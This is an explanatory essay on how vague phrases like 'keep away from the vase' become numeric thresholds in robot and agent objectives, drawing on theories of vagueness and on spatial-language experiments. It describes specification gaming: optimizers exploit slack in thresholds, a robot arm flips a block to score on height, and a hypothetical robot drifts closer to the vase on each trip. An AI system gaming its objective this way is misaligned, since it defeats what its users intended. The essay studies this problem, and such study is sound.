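# Vague spatial terms in objectives: how "close to" and "keep away from" become thresholds, and how optimizers exploit them

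## Background: what vague spatial words mean and how they enter an objective

Vague spatial terms, such as "near", "close to" and "keep away from", relate two things by distance without specifying the distance. People routinely give and follow instructions in these terms with little trouble. But a machine chooses between options by computing a score or checking a condition, so someone has to supply a number for "near", such as an engineer writing a program or a committee writing a standard. Philosophers and linguists have long studied these words, and AI researchers have collected many cases of systems that satisfied the literal wording of a badly written goal. No established field joins the two bodies of research, so tracing how a word becomes a number and then affects behaviour mostly means combining their findings.

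### From a phrase to a path

Suppose a robot stands at the middle of one wall of a room, 10 m from a door in the middle of the opposite wall. A vase stands halfway along the straight line between them. The owner tells the robot to go to the door and keep away from the vase.

"Keep away from" does not specify a quantity to measure, so the programmer picks one. A natural choice is clearance, the smallest distance between a moving agent and the thing it must keep away from, over the whole path. The programmer then picks a threshold, the number at which a written test switches from failed to passed, such as 0.5 m. The test becomes part of the robot's objective, the written quantity or condition that designers build or train a system to maximize or satisfy. The objective might now be to take the shortest path to the door that has a clearance of at least 0.5 m. A route planner then looks for the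 path that does best on this objective. The planner is an optimizer, which is any process that searches for the option scoring best on an objective, including training and evolution. The owner sees the robot go past a vase but does not see any of these steps.

Suppose the owner would call 2 m "away from the vase", would not say that of 5 cm, and is unsure about 0.5 m. A path at 0.5 m still passes the written test, and passes it as well as a path at 2 m. The test's slack is the gap between what it accepts and what the speaker meant the vague phrase to secure. A wider detour lengthens the path without improving its result on the test, so the shortest path falls within this slack. A test can also be too strict. A threshold of 3 m in a room 5 m wide would rule out every path, though the owner plainly thought she was asking for something possible.

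The same steps turn up in actual research code. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained agents to move coloured blocks around a grid on commands such as putting a red circle above a blue square. They had to decide whether a block in the top-right corner of the grid is above one in the bottom-left, and they "arbitrarily" chose to make every such relation mean immediate adjacency. An agent therefore received the reward only when the red circle sat in the cell directly over the blue square. One agent trained on this reward went on to succeed 99.9% of the time by that definition, which counts a circle two cells over the square as a failure, although most English speakers would surely call it "above". Because the programmed definition was stricter than ordinary usage, it left little room for exploitation. A threshold of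 half a metre from a vase may well err in the other direction and accept cases that ordinary usage would exclude.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and omission

"Keep away from" is a vague predicate, meaning that it has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases, with no evident sharp line between them. In a borderline case, competent speakers who know all the measurements still find neither "yes" nor "no" clearly right. In *Context-dependent 'near' and 'far' in spatial databases via supervaluation*, Minock and Mollevik (2013) design a way for databases to answer questions such as which restaurants are near. They point out that when a restaurant is neither near nor far, a more accurate distance does not often help. Philosophers call this inquiry resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness illustrates it by asking whether cutting one head off a two-headed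 man decapitates him, a question that no further examination of the body would settle. The lack of an evident sharp line also gives rise to the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites.

Ambiguity, unlike vagueness, can be resolved by asking the speaker what they meant. "Pass to the left of the armchair" could mean the speaker's left or the chair's own left, and one question settles which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as a word that is ambiguous but not vague, and "bald" as one that seems vague but not ambiguous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead counts the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, in which a single word has many precise readings that lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". The *Ambiguity* entry argues against this because the two meanings of "bat" are definitely meanings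 of the word, whereas the cut-offs are only acceptable ways of making a word more precise. Under either classification, the practical difference remains for somebody writing the robot's test. The owner can say which side of the armchair she meant, but she can't say whether she meant 50 cm or 51 cm.

A general instruction can be followed in several ways, each fully satisfactory. "Go to the door" does not specify which side of a vase to pass on the way. In an example from Bahdanau and colleagues, arrangements in different places and orientations all satisfy a command to build an L-like shape from red blocks. Usually the speaker does not mind which one she gets, but sometimes she does and thought her preference too obvious to mention. An order for filet mignon, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not specify cooked or raw, but a diner who gets it raw will protest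 where a butcher's customer would not.

The raw steak is close to a case of omission, in which nobody wrote down a condition that was needed. If the robot's room also contains a lamp, the robot can stay 2 m from the vase and still knock the lamp over, and no refinement of "away from the vase" would prevent that. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead. The designers had left out two very precise conditions that would have excluded this, namely that the red block be the right way up and that it be lined up with the top of the blue block.

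Context can also make a precise phrase look vague. Yang, Lan and Narasimhan (2020), in *Robust and Interpretable Grounding of Spatial References with Relation Networks*, use the instruction "Reach the cell below the westernmost circle", which picks out different cells on different maps, though on any one map it is clear which cell is meant. "Near" also depends on context, but it is vague as well. Minock and Mollevik assume that borderline cases remain even after the context is fixed precisely. This is plausible, since knowing everything about this owner, this vase and this room still does not make 0.5 m a clear case.

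### How people apply "near" and "above"

Psychologists have measured how people use these words. In an often-cited 1996 experiment, Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler showed people the sentence "The X is near to the O" with a picture. The O was at the centre of an invisible seven-by-seven grid, and the X was in one of the other 48 cells. People rated how well the sentence described the picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). *Spatial Prepositions in Context* (Costello and Kelleher, 2006) reprints the mean ratings. Those along the four straight lines out from the O are as follows:

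| Distance of X from O | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 8.52 | 7.90 | 7.97 | 7.56 |
| 2 cells | 5.91 | 6.13 | 4.97 | 4.78 |
| 3 cells | 4.47 | 4.46 | 3.16 | 3.06 |

In the four corners, the farthest an X could be from the O, the ratings are between 1.74 and 2.13, still above the minimum. The ratings decline gradually, so a threshold based on them is hard to defend as the meaning of "near". If a designer set the threshold at 5, the middle of the scale, an X two cells to the side of the O would count as near, but an X two cells above it, rated 4.97, would not.

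The average ratings would change gradually in much the same way if every participant had a sharp cut-off for "near", each in a different place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the equivalent point about "tall", noting that an S-shaped curve of judgements can come from a sharp threshold whose position varies, for instance around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people don't share a cut-off for "near", but much weaker evidence that each person lacks one. The lack of a shared cut-off is already a problem for the robot's programmer, because the robot will have to serve more than one person.

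Direction words depend mostly on angle. "Above" fits best when one thing is straight over another, and its rated acceptability falls as the upper thing moves sideways. Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding spatial language in perception*, built a model of such judgements and tested it in seven experiments. The model draws an arrow from each part of the reference object to the thing located, gives more weight to the parts that attention falls on, adds the arrows up and compares the direction of the sum with straight up. It accurately predicted people's acceptability ratings across a variety of layouts. Its output, like the ratings, is a degree of fit, so getting a yes or a no from it requires a separate cut-off.

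People's judgements are still graded when they must answer "true" or "false". Reviewing earlier work in *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language*, Vanooteghem and Schaeken (2025) report that the smaller the angle, the more often people answer "true" and the faster they do it. They also collected 236 ratings and 236 true-or-false judgements per person, and used the answers of twenty people to test their own model. Older accounts divided the space around an object into good, acceptable and bad regions. Vanooteghem and Schaeken object that the sharp boundary between regions looks arbitrary, and they replace it with a bell-shaped curve whose steepness differs from person to person. Their results largely supported the model.

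A person can see a whole grid on a screen at once. A robot in a building, or a person in a town, deals with what geographers call environmental space, which people get to know by moving through it. Worboys (2001), in *Nearness relations in environmental space*, collected people's judgements of which places on a university campus are near which others. In a further analysis of experimental data of this kind, Duckham and Worboys use a nearness relation with three values instead of the two in ordinary logic. The third value covers pairs of places that are neither clearly near nor clearly not near. A robot's pass-or-fail test has only two values, so it classifies each of those pairs as either near or not near.

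### What moves the line

The distance that counts as "near" depends most obviously on scale. Mercury is near the Sun at tens of millions of miles, and a plant is near the window at 2 cm. *Nearness as context-dependent expression* (Novel, Grütter and colleagues, 2020) reviews how context changes what "near" covers, over more than seventy journal pages. One influence is the means of travel. *Exploring Spatial Representations in the Historical Lake District Texts* (2024) describes using a language model to extract spatial relations from old writing about the English Lake District. Depending on the means of travel, places more than two or three hours' walk apart can count as near each other in those texts. Where a case was unclear, the researchers had to check the actual proximity before labeling it.

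What counts as near also depends on the speaker's purpose. Minock and Mollevik ask how long she has for lunch, whether it is raining, and whether she wants a restaurant or a hospital. They give each context a name and its own pair of thresholds. In their example, a place is near for a "10-minute stroll" if its distance is below 240 and far if it is above 600. For a "short bicycle ride", the thresholds are 780 and 4,500. A place between the two thresholds is neither near nor far, which allows for borderline cases, but the designer has to justify two numbers for each context instead of a single threshold.

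The meaning of a spatial term can depend more on what the objects are for than on where they are. Costello and Kelleher remark that "near" means something quite different for a bomb than for other objects of the same size. *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers* summarizes an experiment by Coventry, Prat-Sala and Richards in which people's ratings of "the umbrella is over the man" depended on whether the picture showed the umbrella protecting him, which geometry alone would not predict. This suggests that the owner's "away from the vase" is partly about keeping the vase from falling, and that she would choose a different distance for a beanbag.

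The alternatives on display shift the word too. Costello and Kelleher had twelve people rate sentences of the form "the circle is near the triangle" on a scale from 0 to 9. The located object took one of six positions, and a third object either stood in one of seven places, always equally far from the reference object, or was absent. Its mere presence lowered the ratings, even from the far side of the reference object. With T for the located object, L for the reference object and D for the third one, the formula that fitted best was

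proximity(T, L) ≈ −distance(T, L) + distance(T, D).

A thing seems nearer to its reference object the smaller the gap between them, and less near the closer it is to something else. Distance to the reference object alone correlated with the ratings at about 0.93 on average, and accounting for the third object raised this to about 0.99. Each correlation uses only six averaged points, so high values are easy to get, but the improvement appeared for all seven positions of the third object. *Context affairs scale selection for proximity terms* reports the same kind of effect on "near" and "far" in three further experiments. For the robot, this means that moving a side table may change whether a given path counts as near the vase, but it doesn't change the 0.5 m in the program.

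Designers mostly just pick a number. *IDEALI* (2022) describes a system that helps people find things at home, such as glasses or a remote control, by describing where they are. Its thresholds are 0.3 m for "very close", 0.6 m for "near" and 1.2 m for "in the vicinity", and the paper describes them as arbitrarily chosen. In a test with ten people, all ten described the glasses as very close to the lamp. People agree like this in clear cases, so the result doesn't show whether the threshold should be 0.3 m or 0.35 m. Designers can also try to estimate thresholds from how people use the words. *What Do You Mean You're in Trafalgar Square?* (Aflaki, Stock and colleagues, 2022) compares distance thresholds for "near" and other prepositions in descriptions such as "the house near the river". This makes the choice less arbitrary on average, but the averages come from other speakers with other purposes.

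### "Close" and "touching"

Some spatial words have a built-in threshold. The linguist Christopher Kennedy explained how such adjectives differ from context-dependent ones in *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007). The standard for "tall" comes from context, since the word means something like "taller than t" and the speaker leaves t open. The standard for "bent" is minimal, so any bend counts. If one rod is more bent than another, it must be bent, but a child who is taller than another is not necessarily tall.

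"Close" works like "tall". One chair can be closer to the vase than another while both are at the far end of the room, just as one person can be taller than another when both are short. "Touching" is more like "bent", since the slightest contact is enough. An instruction not to touch the vase therefore translates almost directly into a test that clearance stays above zero, and any dispute is over cases like a trailing cable brushing the glaze.

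Designers may therefore be tempted to replace the hard word with the easy one. PuddleWorld, one of the navigation tasks that Yang and colleagues use, gives an agent a positive reward for reaching its goal and negative rewards for stepping in puddles. Avoiding a puddle therefore means only not stepping in it, and a route along the very edge incurs no penalty. That seems fair for puddles, where the aim is to stay dry. But somebody who says "keep away from the vase" wants the agent to stay a comfortable distance from it, and a designer who codes this as "do not touch" lets the agent come closer than that, as long as it avoids contact.

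### The choices inside "avoid"

"Near" can describe a single moment, but "avoid" and "keep away from" describe conduct over time, and the programmer has to decide several things the owner never thought about.

A distance threshold depends on which points the software measures between and what kind of distance it uses. Suppose a robot is 0.6 m wide, a vase is 0.2 m across, and the software measures from centre to centre. A distance of 0.5 m then leaves a gap of 0.1 m between them. Minock and Mollevik assume straight-line distance for simplicity. This is sensible for a vase but less suitable for a restaurant across a river, because the route there may be much longer than the straight line.

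The objective must also specify which moments count. Clearance counts only the moment when the robot is closest to the vase. A programmer might prefer the average distance, which is less sensitive to sensor noise, but a robot that drove at constant speed down the middle of the room and straight through the vase would have averaged 2.5 m from it. Testing only the final state is worse still, because a robot that stayed far from the vase and one that brushed past without toppling it both end up in the same place at the door. The reward model of Bahdanau and colleagues evaluates individual states of the grid, not the moves that led to them, which suits commands to build something but would not suit a command to keep away from the vase.

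The programmer must also choose whether to test the planned path, the sensor log afterwards, or a prediction of where the robot would be in two seconds if it slipped. A plan with a clearance of 0.5 m on a wet floor may pass one of these tests and fail another. Speed also matters to most people, although it is not part of the meaning of "away". They would judge a robot passing half a metre from them differently at a crawl than at full speed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a word multidimensional when it leaves open which features count and how to weigh them, as "good" and "intelligent" do. "Keep away from" seems to be a spatial term of this kind, so a single threshold on clearance sets one dimension and omits the others.

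Whether intention counts is the oddest of these choices. In ordinary English, avoiding something usually means making some effort to miss it. A robot whose route happens to miss the vase has not obviously avoided it, and neither has one whose battery died at the start. A clearance test scores both the same as a robot that steered round the vase. The owner may not care today, but she will when she moves the vase, because only the robot that steered round it can be relied on to do so in its new place.

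### Passing the test and missing the point

Choices like these leave paths that pass the test but still disappoint the owner. When a system takes one, AI researchers call it specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying another's homework, without learning the material. They blame the way the task was written rather than the learning algorithm, since an algorithm that finds a loophole has optimized the written objective well, and a stronger one may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

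The definition assumes that someone can tell whether the intended outcome occurred. Anyone can tell with the upturned block, but with a vague phrase it depends on the case. If the robot leaves 10 cm of air because the software measured from centre to centre, it has plainly met the letter of the instruction but missed its purpose. If it leaves a true half metre, the vase is intact, and the owner cannot say whether the robot kept away, then whether it gamed her instruction is also borderline. Krakovna and colleagues allow for something like this when they place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from loopholes to welcome inventions and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

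## Theories of vagueness and where they put the line

With a threshold of half a metre, a path that clears the vase by 50 cm passes the robot's test and a path that clears it by 49 cm fails. Few people who understand the word "near" would say that one centimetre can matter this much. But if one centimetre never matters, the following argument seems to go through:

1. A distance of 1 cm from the vase is near it.
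2. For every whole number n, if n cm is near the vase, then n + 1 cm is near it too.
3. Therefore 1,000 cm, or 10 m, is near the vase.

Applying the second premise 999 times extends "near" from 1 cm to 10 m, well outside the room. The argument also works in reverse. If 10 m is not near, and coming one centimetre closer never makes the difference, then 1 cm is not near either. This is the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the paradox needs a series of values that decide whether a word applies, barely any difference between neighbouring values, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. Distances from a vase meet these conditions.

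The second premise is a case of the tolerance principle, the claim that a small enough change never turns a case of a vague predicate into a non-case. The term comes from Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). A word is tolerant with respect to a quantity, such as distance, if enough change in that quantity always takes a thing from cases where the word applies to cases where it does not, but some positive amount of change is never enough to affect whether the word rightly applies.

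Wright argues that the vagueness of words like "heap" is more than a failure to choose a cut-off, at least if speakers can discover the rules for a word by reflecting on how they use it. He compares such a failure to two neighbouring states that agree they have a border but haven't agreed where it runs. It doesn't follow that one pace towards the other country always leaves a traveller in the first. But people judge heaps at a glance, and it would be absurd to count grains to decide whether someone had obeyed an order to pour out a heap of sand. If a glance settles the matter, two piles that look alike at a glance must get the same verdict. "Near" is plausibly a word of this kind too, although Wright does not discuss it. The owner judges by eye whether the robot is near the vase, and from across the room she can't distinguish 49 cm from 50 cm, although the robot's range sensor can measure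 the difference.

Rules that tolerate small differences contradict each other once enough small steps are linked together. Wright concludes that speakers cannot simply be following such rules. He suggests that they are more like public-spirited citizens under tax law, which may work only because people don't exploit the loopholes. An optimizer will exploit them, so a rule that works between people may fail when a machine follows it to the letter.

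In *Vague Intensions*, Beall describes the problem as a conflict between two premises that both seem strongly true. The first is that vague words have no cut-offs. The second is that they are useful for marking real differences, which seems to require cut-offs. Most philosophers reject the second premise but disagree about what is wrong with it, and a programmer who has to pick a number would do different things depending on who is right.

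### An exact line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that the second premise is false. On their view, there is a last distance that is near the vase, perhaps 83 cm, and 84 cm is not near. Vagueness is our ignorance of where that line falls. Williamson argues that the line depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, but nobody knows all those dispositions or how they determine the line. Knowledge also needs a margin for error. Someone can know that 60 cm is near only if 61 cm is near as well, since otherwise she would be right by luck. So nobody can know that the last near distance is near. Accepting a sharp but unknowable line lets epistemicists keep classical logic and hold that every statement about nearness is either true or false.

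Even defenders of this view grant that it is hard to believe. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says they must give a reason to think the lines exist and explain why we can't locate them or even clearly conceive of what locating one would be. Wright also objects that Williamson has nothing plausible to say about deliberate approximations such as "about a metre long". Suppose the owner had told the robot to stay "about half a metre" from the vase. She would have said "about" to avoid naming an exact distance, so it would be strange if she had named one anyway.

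Another objection is that if speakers are as reluctant to call 50 cm near as to call it not near, nothing seems to make either answer true. Williamson replies that falsity is just the absence of truth, so such a tie leaves "near" false of 50 cm. Philosophers still dispute this reply. It also has an odd consequence if "away from" is a separate predicate with its own borderline cases, and not just the negation of "near". A tie over both words would then mean that the robot was neither near the vase nor away from it, and whether it had obeyed would depend on which word the owner used.

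If epistemicism is true, a programmer who sets a threshold is estimating a correct value that already exists. This is an inference, since Williamson does not apply his theory to programming. Ratings and records of word use would be evidence about the value but could never determine it to the centimetre. A programmer more worried about breakages than detours would set the threshold above the best estimate.

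### True on every sharpening

Kit Fine (1975) and Rosanna Keefe (2000) think usage leaves open exactly where "near" stops, so there is no hidden line to estimate. A vague predicate can be made exact in many acceptable ways, each called a sharpening (or "precisification"). On their theory, supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

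Suppose the admissible sharpenings of "near the vase" put the last near distance at every whole centimetre from 30 to 120. The theory then gives these verdicts:

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 20 cm is near the vase | True |
| 50 cm is near the vase | Neither |
| 150 cm is near the vase | False |
| 50 cm is near the vase or it is not | True |
| If 50 cm is near the vase, so is 40 cm | True |
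| Some distance is near, and one centimetre more is not | True |

*Shifting Sands* (Graff, 2000) lists the usual limits on what counts as admissible. Clear cases must stay clear, anything that has more of the relevant property than a qualifying case must also qualify, and opposed words such as "near" and "far" must never both apply to the same case.

The last row of the table is the obvious target for critics, because it looks like the sharp line that supervaluationists deny. Supervaluationists reply that it is true that there is a cut-off, but that no statement naming a particular distance as the cut-off is true. Keefe accepts that it is odd for a "there is" statement to be true when no example makes it true, but she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

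Graff instead asks why nearly everyone finds the second premise so attractive if it is false. Fine suggests that this is partly because the breaking point seems arbitrary, as it does when one more straw breaks a camel's back. But people have no trouble believing in last straws. Graff points out that if someone keeps tugging your ear, some tug will make you angry, and nobody is tempted to think that none will just because it seems arbitrary which one does.

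For the robot, the theory suggests requiring a path to count as away from the vase on every sharpening. If "away" means "not near", the clearance must exceed 120 cm. A more lenient designer could penalize only paths that are near on every sharpening, and so accept any clearance over 30 cm. Fine and Keefe recommend neither, but Minock and Mollevik's restaurant database applies the same theory, with a pair of thresholds for each context. The first requirement can be too strict. In a corridor 2 m wide with the vase in the middle, no path clears it by 120 cm, though the owner might be happy with several of them.

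### Nearness by degrees

Joseph Goguen (1969) and Lotfi Zadeh (1975) proposed replacing the two truth values with infinitely many, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. Suppose "n cm is near the vase" is true to degree 1 up to 20 cm, and the degree then falls steadily to 0 at 120 cm. Each centimetre past 20 lowers the degree by 0.01, so "50 cm is near the vase" is true to degree 0.70.

On a standard rule, from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if–then" statement loses only as much truth as its second part falls below its first:

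degree(if A then B) = 1 − (degree of A − degree of B), whenever A is truer than B.

"If 50 cm is near, then 51 cm is near" therefore has degree 1 − (0.70 − 0.69) = 0.99. Each step in the paradox looks right because it is at least 99% true, but a hundred losses of 0.01 add up to 1. Where the fault lies depends on how validity is defined. Under Kenton Machina's definition, an argument is valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. With the steps written out one by one, the sorites falls far short of this standard, because its premises are all at least 0.99 true and its conclusion has degree 0.

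Critics ask where the numbers come from, and why 50 cm should get 0.70 and not 0.68. Nicholas Smith (2008) argues that baldness comes in degrees, so the truth of "he is bald" should too. He also allows a vague word many acceptable interpretations, so no single assignment of numbers has to be the right one. Contradictions cause a separate problem. At 70 cm, "near" and "not near" both have degree 0.5, and the usual rule for "and" takes the lower of the two values, which makes "near and not near" half true. Dorothy Edgington avoids this with degrees that behave more like probabilities and preserve classical logic.

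A single scale may also be unable to rank every case. Two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness without either being plainly redder, and a slow pass at 40 cm may be neither more nor less "away" than a fast one at 60 cm. Graff adds that until someone explains what a degree of truth is, we have no reason to expect people to mistake 0.99 for 1.

A designer who took this view could replace the pass-or-fail test with a penalty based on each path's degree of nearness, such as 0.70 at 50 cm and 0.20 at 1 m. Engineers already use curves that assign such degrees, called membership functions. The penalty no longer jumps between 49 cm and 50 cm, but the planner must then weigh nearness against path length, and a theory of truth does not specify how long a detour is justified to reduce the degree of nearness by 0.1.

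### A line that moves with the question

What counts as near changes with scale and purpose. *Vagueness* (2026) explains that contextualists think the context also shifts slightly at each step of the sorites, so the second premise has no single meaning throughout. Diana Raffman (1994) considered a speaker who is led through the series one step at a time. The speaker has to switch eventually, say from "near" at 80 cm to "not near" at 81 cm. Raffman hypothesized that this switch resembles the flip in an ambiguous picture. Having called 81 cm not near, the speaker would now also call 80 cm and several shorter distances not near. The speaker therefore never separates two neighbouring distances by a single standard.

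Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, attributes the shift to our interests. She proposes that if two things are saliently similar, meaning roughly that someone is actively considering how alike they are, the standard in use applies to both or to neither. So when someone compares two similar distances, either both count as "close" or neither does, and the line falls between some pair that nobody is comparing. In her example, an eccentric collector keeps red paintings in one room and orange paintings in another, and receives a canvas that runs gradually from red to orange. The collector can cut it in half without much thought and truthfully say afterwards that each half is in the right room, but if she agonizes over where to cut, she will never find the place. Graff thinks we treat similar things alike because it is efficient. Somebody making coffee, for example, ignores a few spilled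 grains because telling the two amounts apart would take more effort than it is worth.

The main objection is that this account describes speakers, while the paradox is about the distances themselves. Defenders answer that what counts as a "small" difference is already partly psychological. Jason Stanley also objects that in "if this is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then the next one is", the word "heap" appears only once, so its meaning seems unable to shift. Raffman replies with "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard for "big" plainly changes although the word appears once.

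The practical advice would be to settle the context before choosing a number, and Graff's best example shows that this can remove the paradox. Smith has some coffee grounds. If he wants to brew a cup, it is absurd to suppose that one grain fewer could leave him without enough. If he wants the grounds to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other pan, the same supposition is not absurd. The phrase "enough for Smith's purposes" is the same in both cases, so the vagueness comes from the purpose. The owner of the vase may also have a purpose that sets an exact threshold. If she worries only about the robot's arm, which reaches 48 cm, then 49 cm is enough and 47 cm is not. But if she just dislikes seeing the robot so close, asking her more questions will not produce an exact distance.

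In Raffman's later theory (2014), a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within one context. Two speakers going down through the ages of ballerinas may stop saying "old" at different points, one at 33 and the other at 32, and neither makes a mistake, because a stopping place does not bind anyone else. But a programmer who sets a threshold of 50 cm picks one permissible stopping place and makes it binding, so a path at 49 cm breaks the rule without necessarily going against what the owner asked.

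### The borderline region has no sharp edge either

Adding a borderline category replaces one sharp cut-off with two. Suppose "near" covers distances up to 30 cm, "not near" covers those above 120 cm, and "borderline" covers those in between. Then 30 cm is clearly near and 31 cm is not, which is no easier to believe than the original cut-off. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. Supervaluationists face it when they say which sharpenings are admissible, and degree theorists face it when they say where the degree of truth first drops below 1. Mark Sainsbury concluded that vague words have no boundaries at all, and that falling under one is more like being drawn to a magnet than being put in a pigeonhole.

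*Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* explains Williamson's way of modelling the word "definitely", which both epistemicists and supervaluationists can use. A statement is definitely true at one point in the model if it is true at every point accessible from there. For "near", each point could be a place to draw the line, with access to every line within 5 cm of it. If the line is at 50 cm, only distances up to 45 cm are definitely near, and only those up to 40 cm are definitely definitely near. After ten rounds, only contact with the vase still qualifies. The numbers are invented, but with any fixed margin, a designer who keeps requiring another level of certainty will eventually have no distances left.

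Wright argued in 1975 that if tolerance is built into a word's rules, we cannot sharply divide its definite cases from the rest either. But Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, calls this higher-order vagueness an illusion that comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. Either way, the designer has to stop adding lines somewhere, and could reasonably base the number of lines on how many different actions the robot can take. A robot that can go ahead, ask the owner or turn back needs only two lines, because a third would not change what it does.

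### The self-torturer

A household robot makes the same trip many times, and a series of small changes raises a further problem, which Warren Quinn described in 1990. In his example, a person called the self-torturer permanently wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week she may turn it up by one setting in exchange for $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money seems reasonable every week. If she always takes it, she ends up in such pain that she would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

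The self-torturer's preferences run in a circle, which standard theories of rational choice forbid, although each preference looks ordinary. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman think the theory is at fault. She has what they call a vague project, one that is not completed at any definite moment. Writing a book is another example. No single hour of work is necessary for the book, and in many of those hours the writer would prefer to read the newspaper. A writer who always followed that preference would never produce a book, even though no single choice was a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even when no individual action in it is.

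In their account, a vague project has one requirement that covers the whole period and permissions that apply at particular moments. The writer must do enough to finish the book, and at any given moment she may work on it even if doing something else then would be better, considered on its own. The self-torturer's project of living relatively free of pain permits her to refuse the money, but her project of making money means she may not refuse it from the start. She may stop at any point where the result is acceptable for both projects.

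They add that any solution should allow that a self-torturer offered just one of these choices, with no others to follow, could and perhaps should accept it. They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets all the earlier turns and expects no later ones. He seems reasonable every time he turns the dial, yet he ends up in agony.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that standard theory can handle the puzzle, because it is just a sorites that people have to act on. He uses Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn by nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, so there never seems to be any point in starting. Elson first supposes that a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of utility, that each stone takes half an hour and means giving up 4 units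 of utility from television, and that there are ten hours of daylight. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140. If he waits any longer than that, he loses the cairn, so the claim that waiting never matters is false. When "cairn" is vague, the claim is still false, although nobody can say at which moment it fails.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had expected a reply like this. They say that the self-torturer compares a little more pain with a little more money at each step, so she is not looking for the point where bearable pain ends. Elson answers that this comparison also produces a sorites. In his model, the utility of the money is 5 times the setting, and the disutility of the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Each turn is worth it up to setting 10, but not after that. Real preferences are less exact, so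 there is a borderline zone instead of a single best setting, and she should stop somewhere inside it. If she stops before or after the zone, she has definitely done worse than she could have.

Elson's reply depends on the tolerance principle being false, and nearly all theories of vagueness accept that it is. He admits that if neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, it is still hard to see how refusing $10,000 could ever be right. Others doubt the diagnosis. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that an interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, since less pain is always better and there is no vague threshold at which one has avoided enough. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, suggests that turning the dial may be the better option every time and still, at some settings, not be what the self-torturer ought to do.

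### One centimetre closer on each trip

Suppose the robot passes 2 m from the vase on its first trip and 1 cm closer on each later trip. If we treat the robot and the vase as points, the first change shortens a route of about 10.8 m by 8 mm. After 150 changes the clearance is 50 cm, and after 195 it is 5 cm. The owner would not notice any single change, and even if she did, she would struggle to say that this was the trip on which the robot stopped keeping away.

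This drift requires a test that compares each path with the last one, such as "come no more than 1 cm closer than a path the owner has accepted". With a fixed threshold of 50 cm, a planner looking for the shortest route would go to 50 cm on the first day and stay there. A designer might write the comparative test to avoid picking an arbitrary number, but doing so would put the tolerance principle into the objective. A robot that learned only from complaints could drift in the same way if the owner complained only about changes she noticed and the robot took her silence as approval.

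Anyone who reviews the trips two at a time will approve every step, like the amnesiac self-torturer. Tenenbaum and Raffman do not discuss machines, but their account suggests judging the whole series, for instance by comparing today's path with the first one the owner accepted. The fit is imperfect because they distinguish vague projects from vague aims that a single act could achieve. A single pass at 5 cm is enough to defeat the owner's aim whatever happened before it, while an hour away from the book is never enough to defeat the project.

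The aim of keeping the vase intact for years is a closer match. If each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking it over, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 trips is about 63%, though each trip looks safe. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss smoking in these terms. If each cigarette carries its own small, independent chance of causing cancer, every choice is the same as the one before, so a smoker who thinks the risk worth taking once has the same reason to take it every time.

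Elson says that a rational self-torturer should stop long before the last bearable pain. Similarly, the robot should probably pass farther from the vase than the smallest distance that still counts as "away from" it. Each centimetre closer shortens the route by less than the one before, by 8 mm at a clearance of 2 m but only 2 mm at 50 cm, while the danger to the vase presumably grows. At some point another centimetre is no longer worth the danger, and that point could be well outside the borderline region of "near". A planner can find it only if the objective includes the danger, which a bare clearance test leaves out.

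The most common advice to the self-torturer, according to White (2017), is to make a reasonable plan about when to stop and keep to it. White finds this incomplete, and Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if she planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, she has more money and feels no more pain, so it is unclear what she did wrong. Michael Bratman answers that once she abandons the plan, she has little reason to expect to stop before the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can expect to stop, because the end is plainly unacceptable to her. The designer can't assume this about the robot. If its objective contains only a shorter route and a limit of 1 cm per change, nothing in it makes a clearance of 5 cm unacceptable. A fixed minimum clearance, even an arbitrary one, would stop the drift.

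## From phrase to number: how aviation defined "well clear"

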